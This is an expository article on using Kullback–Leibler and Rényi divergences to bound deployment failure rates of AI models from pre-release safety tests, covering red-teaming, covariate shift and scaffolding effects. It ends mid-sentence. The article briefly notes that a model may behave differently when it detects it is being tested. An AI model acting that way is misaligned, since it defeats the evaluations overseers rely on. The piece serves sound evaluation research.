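# Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergences as measures of how far AI safety evaluations generalise to deployment

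## Safety tests, deployment and the question of transfer

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Rényi divergences come from information theory and measure how far one probability distribution is from another. An AI developer tests a model on one set of inputs before releasing it, and users then give it inputs of their own. If the divergence between the test and user input distributions is small enough, a low failure rate in testing implies a low failure rate in use. Establishing that the distributions are this close for a real system is a separate and usually harder problem.

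The systems being tested are mainly large language models, which produce text in reply to text and increasingly also act through software tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers commonly publish their pre-release test results in a document called a model card or system card. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that regulators have begun to treat such results as the main empirical basis for their decisions. Those decisions therefore depend on what the results imply about behaviour outside the test.

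### What a safety test measures

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, formally describe evaluation in a way that fits most safety tests. The evaluator draws an item, such as a prompt, from a probability distribution, and the model produces an output. A judge, which may be a person or another program, then gives a score based on both the item and the output. In a safety test the score is often pass or fail.

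The evaluator draws test cases from the evaluation distribution, Q. The failure event, A, is the set of cases in which the model does what the test counts as unsafe, and Q(A) is the probability that a case drawn from Q falls in that set. In deployment, the cases come from users and the software they work with. These cases can be treated as draws from a deployment distribution, P, so the failure rate in use is P(A). A test estimates Q(A), but the people who rely on it want to know P(A).

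A "case" here is a prompt together with a reply, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same prompt can bring a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. A is therefore a set of such pairs, and which pairs belong to it also depends on the judge. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an experiment with 9,000 replies from each model to a common set of 90 prompts, scored under narrower and broader definitions of failure. How much worse one model looked than another changed with the definition. Kaur concludes more generally that a harm rate is not a property of a model alone, since the scoring rule, the way of choosing prompts and the threat the tester has in mind can all change the rate for the same model.

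Very small failure rates still matter at scale, because the expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability. If 1 in 10,000 conversations fails, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand failures daily.

### Thirty thousand prompts and no failure

A developer could draw 30,000 prompts independently from Q, run the model once on each, and find no failures even though the true failure rate, Q(A), is above zero. If that rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 30,000 prompts, this result would be almost impossible at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, but it would happen about 74% of the time at 1 in 100,000, so a rate that low remains plausible after the test.

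To put a limit on what remains plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is close to 3/n. This is the "rule of three": after n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. With 30,000 prompts the limit is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

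Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. None of the published series that Eypasch examined contained an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the rule gave upper limits of 0.4% to 12% for the rate of such injuries, depending on the size of the series. AI test sets can also be too small to rule out rare failures. A model that passes every item in AdvBench, a public collection of 520 adversarial prompts, could still have a failure rate of nearly 0.6%.

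A 95% upper limit is also weaker than it may sound. Kaur measures how far a clean run should shift belief between two candidate rates by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rates give to that run. For 520 prompts, and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, which barely changes the odds. For 30,000 prompts, and rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it is about 0.22, which is real evidence for the lower rate but well short of proof. The calculation also needs the prompts to be roughly independent. If a script produced the 30,000 prompts by swapping nouns in 300 templates, they count as fewer than 30,000 trials, and possibly far fewer.

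This arithmetic uses only Q, the evaluation distribution, so the limit it gives may not hold in deployment. Suppose the model always fails on one unusual kind of request and never on anything else, and that such requests make up 1 in 100,000 of the evaluation distribution but 1 in 100 of the deployment distribution. The developer's 30,000 prompts will probably include none of them, and the reported limit of 1 in 10,000 will be correct for the evaluation distribution, because Q(A) is 1 in 100,000. In deployment, the model will fail in about 1 in 100 conversations, which is a hundred times the reported limit.

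More testing of the same sort would not help. With thirty million prompts, the developer would find the unusual request about 300 times and could estimate Q(A) very well, but P(A) would still be 1 in 100. This is why Kaur treats a large enough sample ("statistical sufficiency") and test inputs that represent deployment ("distributional validity") as separate requirements on an evaluation. Wu and colleagues write that performance under one distribution provides "no principled guarantee" about behaviour under others.

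### What can differ in deployment

Safety tests and deployment differ most obviously in their inputs. Bengio and colleagues use "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all, and a general-purpose chatbot works in such a setting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that evaluators across the industry mostly select prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Their own experiments instead replay past conversations to a new model.

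The components around the model can also differ between test and deployment. Users interact with a system that combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface or content filters. It may also include a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), a memory of earlier conversations, and tools such as a web browser. These additions can make deployment safer than the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports tests of harmful requests on the model without its system-level safeguards. Added components can also make deployment less safe, or just different.

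Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how safety scores change when a model runs inside a "scaffold", software that organises how the model works through a task. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds moved the pooled safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, "map-reduce", which splits a task into pieces for separate calls to the model and then merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual models changed much more. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions. If the sign of the effect depends on the model, no general correction factor can convert a bare model's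 score into a finished system's score.

Finally, the model itself may change, because developers often keep training models after testing them and revise them after release. OpenAI cautions in the Astra system card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Even if its parameters stay the same, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

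### Covariate shift

Statisticians usually define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs between two settings while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same (*Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, 2026). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

For a safety test, the outcome is failure or no failure. Let g(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x, and let Q(x) and P(x) be the probabilities of meeting that input in testing and in deployment. Then

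Q(A) = Σ Q(x) g(x)  and  P(A) = Σ P(x) g(x),

where each sum runs over all possible inputs. Covariate shift is the assumption that the same g appears in both sums. The model must behave the same way on each input in both settings, and the judge must apply the same standard. The invented case above satisfies the assumption perfectly: g is 1 for the unusual request and 0 for everything else, in testing and deployment alike, and the whole rise in failures comes from the change of weights from Q(x) to P(x).

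The plausibility of the covariate shift assumption depends on what counts as the input. In the map-reduce experiment, the software that split up the questions often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. If x is the benchmark question, g changed, because the same question led to different behaviour, but if x is the text that each call to the model received, much of the change was in the inputs. If x also includes the system prompt, the stored memory and the results of every tool call, covariate shift holds almost by construction for a fixed model, fixed settings and a fixed judge. However, Q and P then become distributions over entire working sessions, and the developer knows even less about P.

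*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the standard correction for covariate shift also requires every example in the target distribution (here, deployment) to have had some chance of occurring in the source distribution (the test). If deployment contains requests that the test could never have produced, the test provides no information about g on those requests, even if g is constant.

### Red-teaming

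Some safety tests do not try to imitate deployment. In red-teaming, people or programs search for vulnerabilities, often by looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. *AutoRed* (2025) formulates this as finding the prompt x that maximises the expected value of R(y), where y is the model's reply and R is a score that rises with harmfulness. Instead of sampling prompts according to their probabilities under Q or P, a red team chooses prompts for which it expects g(x) to be high, even if users would rarely write them.

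Red-teaming is useful because random sampling is impractical for finding failures that occur once in a million conversations, and because developers need examples of a weakness to repair it. A reproduced failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean replies can rule out. But the proportion of red-team prompts that succeed is not an estimate of P(A). OpenAI's test set of challenging conversations collects cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns in its system card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Another set consists of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) that attacking models wrote to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those older models to do worse on it.

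The proportion of red-team attacks that succeed depends on the attacker's skill as much as on the model. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against both risky and acceptable models, so its success rate provides no evidence about which sort of model the tester has. A low success rate is just as hard to generalise to deployment, since the red team may have searched in the wrong places. When attackers adjust each attempt based on the last reply, the attempts are not independent draws from a fixed Q, so the rule of three does not apply as it stands.

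### The appeal of a single distance

A developer could in principle study how each kind of failure carries over from test to deployment, but there are many kinds of failure, and new models arrive every few months. A distance between P and Q is attractive because it depends only on the two distributions, not on any particular failure. Under covariate shift, one could measure it once on the inputs and apply the result to every failure event and every model evaluated on the same test.

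People who monitor AI systems already use divergences more loosely. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists KL divergence as a way to monitor changes between training data and deployment data, so that an operator can notice drift before it causes failures. The OECD does not vet or endorse the entries, so the listing shows only that the idea is in circulation. According to the entry, KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. In D(P||Q), P is the deployment distribution and Q is the evaluation distribution.

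A divergence used to monitor drift only has to rise when something has changed. Using it to apply a safety test result to deployment requires more. One question is whether a small divergence guarantees that the result transfers. In the invented example, the test and deployment distributions differ on only about one request in a hundred, yet the failure rate in deployment is a thousand times the rate in testing. A useful guarantee would have to specify how small D(P||Q) must be for a run of 30,000 test prompts without a failure to show that P(A), the failure rate in deployment, is below a stated limit.

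The other question is whether anyone can show that the divergence is small. Before release, the developer has no sample from P for the new model, only records of how people used earlier ones. After release, the developer may have millions of conversations to examine, but the inputs on which P and Q differ most can still be too rare to appear in a sample from either.

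## How the two divergences are defined

Both divergences summarise the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a case is in deployment than in testing. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. A Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm. A higher power gives the largest ratios more influence.

### The density ratio

Suppose that a model could receive only three prompts, with these probabilities:

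| Prompt | Testing, Q(x) | Deployment, P(x) | Density ratio, P(x)/Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A homework question | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A question about medicines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

Multiplying a prompt's testing probability by its density ratio gives its deployment probability. The homework and medicines prompts together make up 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 of deployment, and the same calculation works for any set of prompts. Over all three prompts the total is 1, so the average of the ratio under Q is 1. If some prompts are more common in deployment than in testing, others must be less common.

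If the test left out the medicines prompt, Q would be 0 for that prompt while P was still 0.3, and no number multiplied by 0 gives 0.3. Absolute continuity, written P ≪ Q, rules this out by requiring that anything with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The condition applies in one direction only, so the test may contain prompts that no user sends. For those prompts, the ratio is 0.

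Dividing one probability by another works when the possible cases form a list, as pieces of text do. It does not work for continuous quantities. Analysts often compare prompts through embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent what a text means. If the embeddings vary continuously, any exact embedding has probability zero under both P and Q, and the division becomes 0/0. The Radon–Nikodym theorem deals with both situations. If P ≪ Q, there is a function dP/dQ such that

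P(B) = ∫_B (dP/dQ) dQ  for every event B.

This function, the Radon–Nikodym derivative, is the general form of the density ratio. For a list of prompts, the integral is the sum of products used above. For continuous quantities, dP/dQ is the ratio of the two probability densities. More than one function can satisfy the theorem, but any two differ only on a set that has probability zero under Q (Anantharam, 2017, *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences*), so the choice does not affect the divergences.

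### The KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio over deployment cases:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = E_P[ln(dP/dQ)],

where E_P stands for an average under P. If P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the divergence is infinite by definition. For the three prompts it is

0.5 × ln 1 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 3 = 0 − 0.139 + 0.330 = 0.191 nats.

The KL divergence can be read as a measure of evidence. Suppose someone finds a prompt and does not know whether it came from the test or from a user. The medicines prompt triples the odds that it came from a user, and the homework prompt halves them. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so D(P||Q) is the average amount that one deployment prompt adds to the log odds in favour of deployment. Ten independent deployment prompts add 1.91 nats on average, which corresponds to multiplying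 the odds by nearly 7. A small KL divergence therefore means that a typical deployment case looks much like a test case, but because it is an average, a few cases may still look nothing like the test.

### The Rényi divergence

For an order α that is positive and not equal to 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α].

This average is over the evaluation distribution, Q. For the three prompts at order 2, the average of the squared ratio is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5, so the divergence is ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats. The medicines prompt makes up a tenth of the test but contributes 0.9 of the 1.5, and at order 10 it contributes more than 99.9% of the average.

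The same formula can be written as an average over P, because E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α] equals E_P[(dP/dQ)^(α−1)] when P ≪ Q. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio in deployment, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is why the order-2 value of 0.405 exceeds the KL value of 0.191.

For every α above 1, D_α(P||Q) is infinite by convention if P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give an example with two outcomes that shows why this convention is needed. P gives each outcome a probability of one half, while Q gives all its probability to one of them. An average under Q includes only the outcome that Q can produce, where dP/dQ is one half, so E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α] is (1/2)^α. Without the convention,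 the formula at order 2 would give ln(1/4), a divergence of about −1.4 nats between two plainly different distributions.

Below order 1, the Rényi divergence can stay finite without absolute continuity, and it is infinite only if P and Q have no cases in common. In the two-outcome example it is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, at order 1/2, and it grows without limit as the order approaches 1. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, count the ability to compare such distributions as an advantage over KL. For safety testing it also has a drawback, since a finite value may conceal a kind of request that the test could never have produced.

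### Five orders with special meanings

Five orders have simple forms. The last column gives their values for the three prompts.

| Order | What it equals | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −ln of the probability, under Q, of cases that P can produce | 0 |
| 1/2 | −2 ln Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) | 0.090 |
| 1 | KL divergence | 0.191 |
| 2 | ln(1 + χ²) | 0.405 |
| ∞ | ln of the largest density ratio | 1.099 |

The divergences at orders 0, 1 and infinity are defined as limits, because the general formula does not directly give a useful value there. At order 0 only the overlap between the distributions matters. D_0(P||Q) is zero exactly when Q ≪ P, that is, when deployment could produce everything in the test. (The summary list near the start of van Erven and Harremoës's paper prints this condition with P and Q swapped, but their theorem and its proof have it as here.) In the two-outcome example D_0(P||Q) is zero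 even though half of the deployment cases never occur in testing, so a zero at this order is not evidence of good test coverage.

Order 1/2 is the only order at which swapping P and Q never changes the Rényi divergence. At this order, the divergence is D_{1/2} = −2 ln(1 − Hel²/2), where Hel² = Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))² is the squared Hellinger distance.

The KL divergence is the limit of the Rényi divergence as the order rises towards 1. The limit as the order falls towards 1 is usually the same, but for some pairs of distributions with heavy tails, the KL divergence is finite and the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1.

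The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ(P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) is the chi-squared divergence, which is also the variance of the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) under Q. For the three prompts, χ² is 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the order-2 divergence is again ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The maximum divergence, at order infinity, is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, or more exactly of its essential supremum, which ignores exceptions of probability zero. van Erven and Harremoës prove that it also equals the logarithm of the largest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all events A. In the example, therefore, no event, including a failure, can be more than three times as likely in deployment as in testing.

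### Non-negativity and growth with the order

No divergence of order 0 or above is ever negative, and at every positive order it is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. For KL the proof takes one line. Since ln t is never greater than t − 1,

−D(P||Q) = E_P[ln(Q/P)] ≤ E_P[Q/P] − 1 ≤ 0.

Individual terms can still be negative, as the term for the homework prompt was in the calculation above. Because negative terms offset positive ones, an estimate of KL from a sample can be negative even though the true value cannot.

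van Erven and Harremoës also show that the divergence never falls as the order rises. They put several common measures in one chain:

Hel² ≤ D_{1/2} ≤ D_1 ≤ D_2 ≤ χ².

For the three prompts, these are 0.088, 0.090, 0.191, 0.405 and 0.5. An upper limit on the divergence at one order therefore holds at every lower order, but may not hold at higher ones.

The values can be very far apart. In the earlier invented example, one unusual request rises from 1 in 100,000 test cases to 1 in 100 deployment cases. The KL divergence is 0.059 nats, less than a third of the value for the three prompts, and the divergence at order 2 is 2.40 nats. The maximum divergence is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, and is the only one of the three that directly shows the thousandfold rise.

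### Independent parts

Suppose that a case consists of several independent parts, such as N prompts that users send separately. At every order the divergence between the two distributions of whole cases is the sum of the divergences between the parts:

D_α(P_1 × … × P_N || Q_1 × … × Q_N) = D_α(P_1||Q_1) + … + D_α(P_N||Q_N).

The density ratio of a sequence of independent parts is the product of the parts' ratios, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For a session of ten independent draws from the three prompts, KL is therefore 1.91 nats, compared with 0.191 for a single prompt, and the maximum divergence is 10 × ln 3, about 11 nats. A session of ten medicines prompts is 3^10, or 59,049, times more likely in deployment than in testing. A reported divergence therefore needs a unit of analysis as well as an order, since "0.2 nats" could describe a single prompt or a whole session.

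### The KL chain rule

Real conversations do not have independent parts, because each reply depends on the prompt before it. KL still splits into a sum. If X is the prompt and Y is the reply, then

D(P_XY||Q_XY) = D(P_X||Q_X) + E_P[D(P_{Y|X}||Q_{Y|X})],

where P_{Y|X} and Q_{Y|X} are the distributions of replies to a given prompt in deployment and in testing. The term D(P_X||Q_X) measures the change in prompts. The remaining term takes the change in replies to each prompt and averages it over the prompts that users send. Under covariate shift it is zero, and if the developer has retrained the model since the test, it measures the effect of the retraining on replies. One can apply the rule repeatedly to split the divergence over a long conversation into a contribution from each step.

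Rényi divergences have no chain rule of this simple form. In the appendix to *Shifted Composition III* (2024), their "composition rule" replaces the average over prompts with a supremum, in practice the worst prompt. The difference is large if a model changes only on rare inputs. Suppose the prompts have the same distribution in testing and deployment, and the replies differ on only 1 prompt in 1,000, by 5 nats at every order. The KL chain rule gives 5/1000, or 0.005 nats, for prompts and replies together. Calculating the Rényi divergence of order 2 directly gives ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e^5), or 0.138 nats, but the composition rule gives only an upper bound of 5 nats. An exact rule does exist, but it averages over a reweighted distribution of prompts that depends on α, so a sample of deployment prompts is not enough to compute it directly.

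Without the chain rule, changes in the steps of a conversation may not add up as expected. *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence* (2026) gives a counterexample with n coin tosses. Under Q, the tosses are fair and independent. Under P, they are all heads with probability s, and otherwise they are generated as under Q. Each toss is therefore slightly more likely to be heads under P, but at any fixed order below 1, the Rényi divergence of the whole sequence stays below a limit that does not depend on n. When s is 1/100, the divergence of order 1/2 never exceeds about 0.010 nats, while KL divergence reaches 0.64 nats at 100 tosses and keeps growing with n.

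### Data processing

Analysts seldom compare full conversations. They sort prompts by topic, compute embeddings or record only whether the model failed. The data-processing inequality says that if the same procedure turns X into Y under both distributions, then

D_α(P_Y||Q_Y) ≤ D_α(P_X||Q_X)

at every order from 0 to infinity. The procedure may include randomness, as a language model does. Coarser data can make two distributions harder to tell apart, but never easier.

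In the three-prompt example, a classifier that separates only coding from everything else would label half the prompts as coding in both testing and deployment. The divergence between the two sets of labels would be zero at every order, although questions about medicines are three times as common in deployment as in testing. Separating only homework from everything else would give a KL divergence of 0.092 nats, about half the true value. The divergence between topic labels is thus a lower bound on the divergence between the prompts. A large value shows that testing and deployment differ, but a small one may only reflect coarse labels. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that a finite set of labels can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to its full value, but an analyst does not know in advance which set to use.

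The inequality is also useful to the developer. Under covariate shift, the same model answers each prompt and the same judge gives a verdict, in both evaluation and deployment. The divergence for prompts, replies and verdicts taken together is therefore the same as for prompts alone. Keeping only the verdict can lower the divergence but not raise it, so an upper bound on the divergence between prompts also applies to verdicts, which leads to inequalities for failure rates.

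### Why the direction matters

For the three prompts, D(P||Q) is 0.191 nats and D(Q||P) is 0.167 nats, so the choice of direction matters little here, but it can change the result entirely for a red-team sample.

Suppose that a red team restricts itself to one dangerous region R of deployment traffic, such as requests about making weapons, and that P(R) = 1/1000. It draws its prompts from that region in the proportions in which users send them. Then Q is P conditioned on R, and every prompt in R is 1,000 times likelier in the red-team set than in deployment. Outside R, the red-team probability is zero. With the distributions in the order Q, P, the density ratio is always 1,000 for a prompt that the red team could draw, so

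D_α(Q||P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln(1000^(α−1)) = ln 1000,

or about 6.9 nats. The order cancels out. van Erven and Harremoës show that conditioning on an event is the only case in which a finite Rényi divergence is the same at every order.

In the other direction, 99.9% of deployment traffic lies outside R, which the red team never tested. Absolute continuity therefore fails, so D_α(P||Q) is infinite at order 1 (KL) and above. Below order 1, it equals α/(1 − α) × ln 1000, which is 6.9 nats at order 1/2, where both directions give the same value, and 62 nats at order 0.9.

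Safety testers want to know whether Q covers the cases that occur under P, so D(P||Q) is the relevant direction. Its infinite value is correct here, since perfect behaviour on the red-team set would not constrain the failure rate on the other 99.9% of traffic. D(Q||P) is finite, but it measures how concentrated the red-team set is.

If half the test prompts come from the red team and half are random draws from deployment, no prompt is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test. The maximum divergence D_∞(P||Q) then falls from infinity to at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however small R is. However, many red-team sets include invented prompts that no user would send, which can make D(Q||P) infinite.

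### Origins and conventions

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended Claude Shannon's definition of information to general probability distributions. They were interested in statistical discrimination, the problem of telling which of two populations the data came from. *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists "information for discrimination" and "directed divergence" among the later names for their measure. Information theorists also call it relative entropy.

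In 1961 Alfréd Rényi asked which quantities could serve as measures of information. Shannon's entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a distribution, is additive, meaning that the entropy of two independent experiments together is the sum of their separate entropies. Rényi observed that many other quantities are also additive, and introduced the entropies of order α among them. He introduced the divergences of order α as part of the same work, and used them to prove that certain random processes settle into a stable distribution. By 2012 the properties of these divergences were scattered through the literature, often proved only for finite sets of outcomes. Van Erven and Harremoës wrote their paper as a reference that covers the general case.

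The definitions above follow that paper, but Birrell and colleagues and Anantharam scale the Rényi divergence differently, with 1/(α(α − 1)) in front of the logarithm instead of 1/(α − 1). If R_α is their version, then D_α = αR_α. KL is unchanged, but the order-2 divergence of the three prompts becomes 0.203 instead of 0.405. Their scaling makes it simpler to reverse the direction, since R_α(P||Q) equals R_{1−α}(Q||P) for orders between 0 and 1. However, R_α does not always grow with the order: for the three prompts it is 0.191 at order 1, 0.203 at order 2 and 0.196 at order 3, and it tends to zero as the order goes to infinity. Birrell and colleagues also write Q first, so their Q corresponds to P here.

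The base of the logarithm varies too. Rényi used base 2, which gives values in bits. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Anyone comparing published values therefore needs to check the order, scaling, direction and base.

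## From a divergence to a bound on failures in deployment

A developer who knows the failure rate in testing, Q(A), and the divergence between the test and deployment distributions can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, P(A). The limit depends heavily on the order of the divergence. If the model fails 1 test in 10,000 and the divergence is 1 nat, the failure rate in deployment could be as high as 15.5% for KL divergence, 1.3% for Rényi divergence of order 2, and 0.027% for maximum divergence.

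The proofs assume that the divergence is known, although it is hard to estimate. They also assume covariate shift, so the model fails on a prompt x with the same probability g(x) in both settings. Every bound rises with Q(A), so an upper limit on Q(A) can be used in place of its exact value. If the model doesn't fail on any of 30,000 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on Q(A) is 1 in 10,000, and any limit on P(A) calculated from it holds with the same confidence.

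### One verdict instead of many prompts

By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts is at most the divergence between the prompts under covariate shift.

A verdict has only two outcomes, so one number describes its distribution. Let p = P(A) and q = Q(A), and let d_α(p||q) be the Rényi divergence of order α between a verdict that fails with probability p and one that fails with probability q. Then

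d_α(p||q) ≤ D_α(P||Q).

The right side compares two distributions over every possible prompt, and the left side compares two percentages, p and q. For a fixed q, the left side is zero when p = q and grows as p rises above q, so a limit on the divergence also limits p, and solving for p gives that limit.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this reduction to extend a classical tool for proving that some statistical problems are hard. The extended version also covers graded scores, so if a judge rates harm from 0 to 1, the inequality holds with average scores in place of failure rates. The proof draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each case and counts the case as a failure if the number is below the case's score. The number is drawn the same way in evaluation and deployment, so it adds no divergence, and the probability of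 failure equals the average score.

### The KL bound

At order 1, the divergence between the two verdicts is

kl(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

so the inequality becomes kl(P(A)||Q(A)) ≤ D(P||Q). No simple formula gives p from q and the divergence, but a computer can find it quickly by trying values. A slightly weaker bound is easy to work out by hand. Separating the logarithms gives

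kl(p||q) = p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) + [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The middle term is never negative, and the bracket is never below −ln 2, its value at p = 1/2. So kl(p||q) is at least p ln(1/q) − ln 2, and rearranging gives

P(A) ≤ (D(P||Q) + ln 2) / ln(1/Q(A)).

For Q(A) = 1/10,000 and a divergence of 1 nat, the bound is 1.693/9.210, or 18.4%. Solving the original inequality numerically gives a tighter bound of 15.5%. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the formula also bounds the average deployment rate over a suite of tests, each with its own P and Q, if one uses the average divergence and the average test rate.

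A better test result does not lower the limit by much in either version, because Q(A) enters through its logarithm. If the developer lowers the test failure rate a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, the numerical limit falls only from 15.5% to 9.5%.

The hand formula also fails badly when the divergence is small. At zero divergence the two distributions are identical and P(A) must be 0.01%, yet the formula still gives ln 2/9.210, or 7.5%. For small Q(A), Gerchinovitz and colleagues give an alternative that does shrink to Q(A):

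P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(D(P||Q)/ln(1/Q(A))).

At 1 nat, however, this gives 33%. Anyone who needs a precise limit should solve the original inequality.

### The bound for orders above 1

For higher orders, the proof starts from the density ratio. Let 1_A equal 1 for a failure and 0 for any other case. Weighting the test failures by their density ratios gives the deployment rate:

P(A) = E_Q[(dP/dQ) × 1_A].

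Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For non-negative f and g and any α above 1,

E[fg] ≤ (E[f^α])^(1/α) × (E[g^β])^(1/β), where β = α/(α − 1).

Take f = dP/dQ and g = 1_A. Raising 1_A to a power leaves it unchanged, so the factor with g is Q(A)^((α−1)/α). The definition of the Rényi divergence makes E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α] equal to e^((α−1)D_α), so the factor with f is e^((α−1)D_α/α). Multiplying them gives

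P(A) ≤ (e^(D_α(P||Q)) Q(A))^((α−1)/α).

At order 2 the exponent is 1/2. With Q(A) = 1/10,000 and a divergence of 1 nat, the limit is the square root of 0.000272, or 1.65%. Reducing the failure rate in testing a hundredfold lowers this limit tenfold. As α falls towards 1, the exponent falls towards 0 and the limit rises to 100%, so the bound for KL has to be proved separately.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove this inequality as a lemma. They were studying how to combine predictors from several sources, such as reviews of films, books and restaurants, into a predictor for a new kind of text, such as travel reviews. Their lemma is about the average of a loss L that lies between 0 and M:

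E_P[L] ≤ (e^(D_α(P||Q)) E_Q[L])^((α−1)/α) × M^(1/α).

If L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then M = 1 and the lemma becomes the bound on failure rates. The lemma also applies directly to harm scores. If a judge scores replies from 0 to 10 and the average score in testing is 0.001, an order-2 divergence of 1 nat limits the average in deployment to at most 0.165. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derive the same bound on event probabilities from a general identity for averages dominated by rare events.

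### The bound at order infinity

Replacing dP/dQ by its largest value, e^(D_∞), in the formula for P(A) gives

P(A) ≤ e^(D_∞(P||Q)) Q(A).

If the Rényi divergence D_∞(P‖Q) between deployment P and testing Q is 1 nat, a failure A with a rate of 0.01% in testing has a rate of at most e times that, or 0.027%, in deployment. This limit is proportional to Q(A), so a hundredfold reduction in the test failure rate lowers it a hundredfold. The bound also follows from van Erven and Harremoës's theorem that e^(D_∞) is the largest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all events A.

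For a measured failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a divergence of 1 nat, the results are:

| Order | Limit from the formula | Limit from solving the two-outcome inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 1.65% | 1.32% |
| ∞ | 0.027% | 0.027% |

Each row describes a different change in traffic. For a given pair of distributions, the divergence grows with the order, so a pair with a maximum divergence of 1 nat has a KL divergence of at most 1 nat and usually much less. The order that gives the lowest limit therefore depends on the pair.

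### A lower limit on deployment failures

Exchanging P and Q turns the upper limit into a lower one. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* has the inequality in this form, for every event and every order above 1. As *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) puts it in symbols,

P(A) ≥ Q(A)^(α/(α−1)) × e^(−D_α(Q||P)),

where the exponent of Q(A) becomes 1 at order infinity.

The divergence here is D(Q||P), which can be finite for a red-team sample even when D(P||Q) is infinite. For the earlier red team that tested only 1/1000 of deployment traffic, D_α(Q||P) was ln 1000 at every order. If half of that team's prompts produce a failure, the order-infinity version gives P(A) ≥ 0.5/1000, so at least 1 in 2,000 deployment prompts produces a failure. The same sample gives no upper limit on P(A), because D(P||Q) is infinite. A result like this can therefore prove that a model is too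 unsafe to deploy, but not that it is safe enough.

### An adversary who moves probability onto the failures

Better proofs could not improve these upper limits much. Suppose that an adversary knows exactly which cases fail and may choose any deployment distribution P, as long as D_α(P||Q) is at most δ. Mansour and colleagues construct a strategy for this adversary, for a model that either always or never fails on a given input. The adversary multiplies the probability of every failing case by the same factor r, and scales down all other cases equally to make room:

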